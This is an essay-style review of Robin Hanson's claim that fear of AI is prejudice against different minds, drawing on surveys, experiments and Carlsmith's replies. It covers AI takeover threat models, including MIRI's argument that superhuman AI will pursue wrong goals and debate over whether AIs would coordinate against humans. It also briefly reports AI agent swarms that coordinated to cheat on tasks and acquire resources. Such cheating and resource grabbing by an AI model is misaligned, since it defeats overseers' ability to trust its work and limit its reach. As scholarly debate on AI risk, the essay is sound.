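Interviews give similar evidence. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and robots in healthcare in the general population* labels one group of answers "anxiety about non-human intelligence". The label covers machines that act independently or that look and behave like a person, so it supports Hanson less directly than its name suggests. The clinicians' review *Artificial intelligence anxiety* likewise ties anxiety about the human-machine boundary to AI that seems to have human-like consciousness, emotions and judgment.

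A machine's independence can frighten people whatever the machine looks like. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) found that robots presented as autonomous made participants feel more threatened, both in their safety and resources and in their identity and uniqueness as humans. Participants were also more willing to support a halt to robotics research.

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 2,702 participants in total. They described an AI as autonomous, as sentient (able to sense and feel), as both or as neither. Autonomy raised the perceived threat of AI more than sentience did. An AI that can feel is more like a human than one that cannot, but describing an AI as sentient did not consistently change how threatening people found it. It did more than describing the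 AI as autonomous to make people consider AIs' moral interests.

Hanson could reply that people don't "other" simple tools such as toasters. A machine may have to seem like an agent before people can treat it as a member of a rival group, and autonomy would make it seem like one. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim, because fear would no longer rise steadily with difference. It would be greatest for machines similar enough to us to have aims of their own but different enough for people to doubt those aims. Participants who expect an autonomous AI to be harder to stop would show the same pattern without any othering.

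Some human-like cues make people more willing to work with AI. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* (Yan, 2026) reports six studies in which 1,128 Chinese participants imagined an AI joining their team. In one study, half the participants read about a partner called Archie and half about a tool labelled HAP. Archie's group was more willing to collaborate by 0.36 standard deviations, which means that about 64% of them scored above the HAP group's average if the scores follow a bell curve. In three studies where participants imagined a more or a less human-like partner, the differences were up to 0.68 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 75%. In another study, participants found an AI with a human name that spoke in the first person warmer than one described as an algorithm, but they were no more willing to work with it.

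The advantage of human likeness disappeared in Yan's last study, which used pictures of robots. More human-like robots looked less competent, and participants were no more or less willing overall to collaborate with them. Participants who felt that robots threatened human uniqueness reacted worse to the human-like pictures. With each additional point of felt threat, the effect of human likeness on willingness fell by about 0.4 points. Yan measured this threat only after participants had stated their willingness, so their reaction may have caused the feeling of threat, rather than the reverse. In two of the studies, the imagined partners also differed in their described emotions, adaptability and expected performance, so people may have preferred the human-like one because it seemed a better colleague.

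These results fit Hanson's idea of partiality better than his idea that difference causes fear. People who resent a machine for being too much like them are defending a boundary between "us" and "them", and they may defend it more when it is hard to see. Familiarity with AI doesn't necessarily remove that boundary. Marketplace reports that frequent AI users in the Chapman survey worry less about AI, but optimists may simply use it more, and Travis M. found no link between self-rated knowledge of AI and concern. In *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, people with more experience of AI identified more strongly with humanity as a whole. The researchers suggest that AI acts as an outgroup, which leads people of different nations to see one another as "we". Identifying with humanity in this way is not the same as being hostile to AI.

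None of these experimenters held the harm participants expected constant while varying how alien the AI was, so the prediction that matters most for Hanson remains untested. Their participants also judged only present or near-future AIs, shown as robots in pictures, teammates with names or short descriptions. Hanson's AI descendants may think in ways that no picture conveys and hold values that no current machine has. How a person feels about an android's face or a chat with Archie can therefore differ from how they feel about a distant AI civilisation and what it will want.

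## Whether fear of a different kind of mind is a prejudice

If the missing experiment showed that difference frightens people even when they expect no extra harm, Hanson would be right about the cause of the fear, but the fear could still be justified. For example, many people recoil from snakes by instinct, and some snakes are venomous.

The fear could be a prejudice in two ways. People may believe AIs are dangerous just because AIs are unlike them, and keep believing it whatever the evidence. Or they may care less about what happens to a mind just because it isn't human. Hanson makes both charges and supports them with an argument about how the fear evolved.

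### The argument from evolution

In a 2023 post, Hanson says humans generally seem to be warier of something the more it differs from what they know. They distrust creatures unlike themselves and side with more familiar creatures against them. Something strange and powerful can make the hairs on the back of their necks stand up. Hanson wants people to override this reaction to AI. He argues that natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even very different ones, and that AIs will inherit humour, love, stories, markets and law from us.

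A commenter replied that humans also evolved instincts against predators, parasites and hostile tribes. If AIs turn out to behave more like these than like loving great-great-grandchildren, the instinctive fear of them is justified.

An alarm can also be worth heeding when it is usually false. If an attack would harm an animal a hundred times as much as running away, the animal should run whenever the chance of attack is above 1%, even though as many as 99 in 100 of its escapes may be needless. Hanson complains that frightened people ignore how low the chances are and how much warning they would get, which is a fair criticism of someone who would heed the alarm however small the chance. But a person who thinks extinction would be thousands of times worse than slowing AI down can reasonably heed it at odds well below 1%.

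Hanson gave a fuller account in *Fertile Factions*, a May 2023 post on Overcoming Bias. He calls a faction "fertile" if its members carry more of your genes or memes (ideas and habits that spread from mind to mind) than other people do. Nations, religions and professions are examples. Selection can directly favour a habit of supporting such groups, but it cannot favour supporting your own generation against later ones, because later generations carry your genes and memes too. Hanson suggests that people learned to support many particular fertile factions and then generalised to a simpler habit of supporting whoever is most like them.

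Hanson thinks opposition to AI comes from this simpler habit. He compares it to banning space travel for fear that settlers will one day leave Earth an economic backwater, and to resisting "mirror" children, imaginary humans built from mirror-image molecules and so immune to ordinary diseases. In each case, he argues, the newcomers could carry the memes of the people who came before them. AIs could join our religions, professions and fandoms. Opposing them would make evolutionary sense only for people who expect to be worse than average at passing their memes on to AIs.

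The obvious objection is that AIs have no human genes. One commenter on the neck-hairs post imagined animals that adopt infants at random from their whole species. They would have more "descendants", but selection would not favour the habit, because the adopted infants would not inherit it. Another commenter asked whether super-intelligent llamas that humans bred and looked after would count as our descendants.

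Hanson answers that memes count as well as genes. This works only if AIs take on our memes, and a reader of *Fertile Factions* objected that artificial minds might have completely alien memes and mental features, in which case supporting them would end our memes. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they can reproduce many of our ideas, but Hanson and his critics disagree about whether they will act on those ideas once they are powerful.

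Hanson's exception for people who are worse than average could also cover nearly everyone. In a society of 1,000 people, each might supply 0.1% of the memes. If AIs then came to make up almost all minds and took half their memes from ten of these people, perhaps those who built them, the other 990 would supply about 0.05% each, so 99% of the population would lose half its share. Hanson can reply that the total matters too. If civilisation grew tenfold, each of the 990 would still have about five times as many copies of their memes as before. People who care about their share and people who care about the total would therefore reach opposite conclusions.

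Even if the fear came from an over-generalised habit, that would not make it a mistake. Hanson draws a comparison with sex, saying that evolution selected for fertile sex and people generalised the desire to many infertile kinds. Few people conclude from this that they should give up infertile sex.

Hanson has a separate argument for distrusting the intuition. In his Overcoming Bias synthesis of the AI-risk conversations, he cites research in which exposure to moral philosophy changed people's views by making them rely less on intuition. He also quotes a passage that names two common signs that an intuition is wrong: it arose through historical accident, or it hides a bias towards oneself or one's group. Favouring humans over AIs looks like a bias towards one's group. But when Hanson asks people to welcome AIs, he appeals to their wish for descendants who carry on their memes, and that wish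 also has an evolved and self-serving origin.

### Carlsmith's reply

Joe Carlsmith's essay of January 2024 moves the argument from the origin of the fear to its object, the AIs themselves.

Hanson's Quillette essay blamed part of the fear of AI on an aversion to minds made of metal. Carlsmith considers this a misunderstanding. He replies that people who are very worried about AI, such as Yudkowsky, do not mind that AIs run on silicon and are generally happy to care about the welfare of AIs that can feel. He does worry that humanity as a whole will treat digital minds horribly. The charge of prejudice may therefore fit some of the public better than it fits the writers Hanson was arguing with.

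Some differences also warrant fear. Carlsmith gives the example of Bob, who differs from you in being willing to murder. If Bob gains power, you have good reason to guard your children and try to restrain him. Carlsmith insists that "not all fear is hatred", though he takes seriously the fact that people have often mistaken harmless differences for murderous ones.

He also points out that opponents of racism and similar vices seldom defend difference for its own sake. They usually appeal to something people share despite their differences, such as being persons or being able to feel. An ethics based on shared traits has to exclude things that lack them. Owning a laptop is acceptable and owning a slave is not, and only a difference between the two can explain why. Whether an AI is more like the laptop or the slave depends on what the AI is like, so calling fear of it "othering" doesn't settle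 the question.

Hanson would say that AIs will not be like Bob, because fitting human roles will give them roughly human values and law will restrain them. Carlsmith thinks neither step is argued well enough. An AI may do its job well without sharing the values of the people it works for, just as an embezzler can do good accounting work for years. Laws against killing and robbing humans might also stop working if AIs held most of the hard power.

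Hanson can reply that law and competition already restrain firms and nations, which are far more capable than any individual. But firms and armies today need many people to do their work, which gives those people some power over them. An economy run by AIs might not need human labor.

### Strangeness as a reason for fear

People who call AI alien may be giving a short version of a reason to fear it. In October 2025 the blogger Dynomight argued for worrying about AI by comparing it to aliens with an IQ of 300 who were coming to visit. A person could be uneasy about these aliens without knowing how they would do harm.

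The unease depends on a mind being both more capable than us and having goals we don't know. People don't fear a toddler whose goals they can't work out, and patients welcome a surgeon far more skilled than they are because they know what the surgeon is trying to do. A mind with both traits is dangerous because we can't predict what it will attempt or count on stopping it.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written for Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a stronger version. It argues that AI will not stop at human ability, that superhuman AI will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong goals, and that the result would be lethal. To show how fast ability can grow, it notes that Go programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year. Strangeness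 matters in this argument only because it makes the wrong goals likely, so someone who accepted the argument would stop worrying about an AI, however odd its mind, if they became sure that its goals were good.

If Hanson is right that people fear AI because it seems alien, Dynomight's comparison has a weakness, because the word "aliens" would itself provoke that fear. It would help to replace the aliens with human visitors from an unknown country who also have an IQ of 300. If people were just as uneasy about these visitors, ability and unknown goals would explain the unease. If they were less uneasy, they might be showing partiality toward humans, or they might reasonably assume that humans share more of their goals.

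In his synthesis, Hanson expects our AIs to differ from an alien civilisation's AIs as much as we differ from the aliens who built them. AIs made on Earth will inherit many legacies from us. Visiting aliens would inherit none, so a fairer comparison would be with aliens who hatched here and grew up on our libraries. They would know us well, and we would know something about them, though they could know what humans value without valuing it themselves.

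Carlsmith's more recent essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), separates alien from dangerous in another way, arguing that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. It criticises a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith wrote the essay before he joined the AI company Anthropic, according to *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, a December 2025 talk in which he spoke only for himself.

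If Carlsmith is right, Hanson could be wrong that AIs will resemble us but still right that their strangeness is a poor reason for alarm. Whether an AI behaves safely when the stakes are high would matter more than whether it thinks as people do. Its behavior is harder to find out about, because nobody can safely give an AI a real chance to seize power to see what it does.

### Whether AIs would take one side

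A commenter on Carlsmith's 2024 essay thought Carlsmith had missed part of Hanson's charge of othering, which is that people who other a group tend to see its members as all alike and united. Hanson denies that AIs will form a natural coalition against humans. The commenter compared AIs with smart people, who could in principle band together and defeat everyone else but don't, because they have different interests and hardly think of themselves as a group. If AIs are like this, future conflicts will have humans and AIs on both sides, and stories in which "the AI" acts as a single agent become much less convincing.

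This is one of Hanson's better points, because many people who argue that AI is dangerous do assume, without defending it, that AIs would form a united side. But some people worry about AI without treating all AIs as alike. A commenter on Hanson's synthesis objected that Yudkowsky has long based his argument on how varied possible AIs are. In that argument, humans differ only modestly, while AIs could have almost any goals, most of which would leave no room for us.

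AIs could also cooperate without any sense of kinship. *Michael Thiessen's Shortform* reports that Yudkowsky often answers hopes about competing AIs by saying that the AIs will coordinate with each other but not with us. Hanson doubts this, but some early evidence goes against him. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms of AI agents at OpenAI that coordinated over the summer to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. But these agents came from one company, so the episode is weak evidence about whether AIs made by rivals and serving different owners would unite.

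Thiessen prefers an argument that doesn't depend on a coalition. An AI that defends your home cannot just wait for attacks, because another AI could cut off the power or destroy its chips with a laser. To guard the home reliably, it would have to monitor and control a huge area around it. Many AIs, each loyal to a different owner, could therefore leave ordinary people with little control over anything. Similarly, European empires fought one another for centuries, but their rivalry seldom saved the peoples they colonised.

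### Harm and loss

Hanson and his critics disagree about what AIs will do, and also about whether it would be bad for AIs to replace us if nobody came to harm. One commenter on the neck-hairs post, after hours of reading and listening to Hanson, could not tell whether he thinks a truly bad outcome is impossible or just very unlikely. A commenter on the synthesis concluded that Hanson does not deny that AI will eventually end biological humanity, and does not mind because he sees AIs as descendants. The commenter called this "a difference in values, not a difference in the predicted outcome".

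| | Would regard replacement by AI heirs as a loss | Would not, if the heirs inherit enough from us |
|---|---|---|
| Expects AIs to attack humans | Fears the attack and the future after it | Fears only the attack |
| Expects any takeover to be peaceful | Fears a future in which nobody is attacked | Has little to fear, as Hanson thinks |

Evidence about how AIs behave can move a person between the rows, but moving between the columns also takes a moral argument. Hanson's policy advice depends mostly on the rows. In May 2023 he wrote that even if he felt much more partial to humans, it would be far too early for strong regulation, because an apocalypse soon would require too many unlikely things to coincide. He was willing to support cheap measures, such as making firms liable for foom, insuring people against mass job loss and requiring companies to train AI on secure operating systems. His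 judgement about timing could become outdated as AI improves, regardless of one's view of factions.

Hanson describes AI as our civilisation's expansion into "mind-space", much like an expansion into the solar system. He sees no strong reason to favour humans over AIs, just as he sees none to favour people on Earth over settlers elsewhere. But the settlers' success would leave people on Earth alive and free to have children, so the comparison is reassuring only if the AIs' success would do the same for humans.

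Favouring one's own side is not always prejudice. Parents feed their own children first without believing that other children matter less. Similarly, someone may want humanity to continue and still wish AIs well. Hanson would answer that AIs are our children too, which brings back the question of how much they will inherit from us. It may also matter whose children they are. A commenter asked how most people would feel if all of Earth's descendants came from a single family from another culture. Many would probably feel a loss, even though those descendants would be human.

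Others see danger in too little partiality toward humans. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, no matter who enjoys it. By that standard, preferring humans to equally happy AIs is a bias. But even this moral dispute depends partly on whether AIs can feel. If they could not, the cosmos would contain no bliss, and a utilitarian should regard the replacement of humanity as a catastrophe.

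Carlsmith concedes most to Hanson on the drift of human values. He thinks Hanson may overestimate how different future humans will be, and how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by us if they thought it over. Yet he finds the point "important and uncomfortable", and considers what would follow if Hanson were right. If human values drifted so far that our descendants built a world as worthless to us as one full of paperclips, anyone who wants the future to have value would have a reason to steer the values of future humans as well as those of AIs. Hanson's comparison of AIs with future humans, which he makes to calm people about AIs, could therefore make them worry more about humans.

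Hanson asks in return whether we aren't glad that the Greeks did not make us more like themselves. We are, but Carlsmith replies that almost any creature is glad to have the values it has, even one that wants to maximise suffering. He thinks we should ask whether the Greeks would be glad after careful reflection. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps we could persuade him that he was wrong, and he would then welcome the change. Hanson cannot easily give this answer, because he thinks reason had only a modest influence on how values changed.

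Carlsmith is still uneasy about controlling what later minds will value. Hanson complains that people worried about AI want AIs "far more locked down and thoroughly brainwashed" than they would accept for most humans. Carlsmith answers that choosing which of two possible people will come to exist does not brainwash either of them. But he admits that today's AI training is not much like making a mind from scratch and raises more serious worries about brainwashing.
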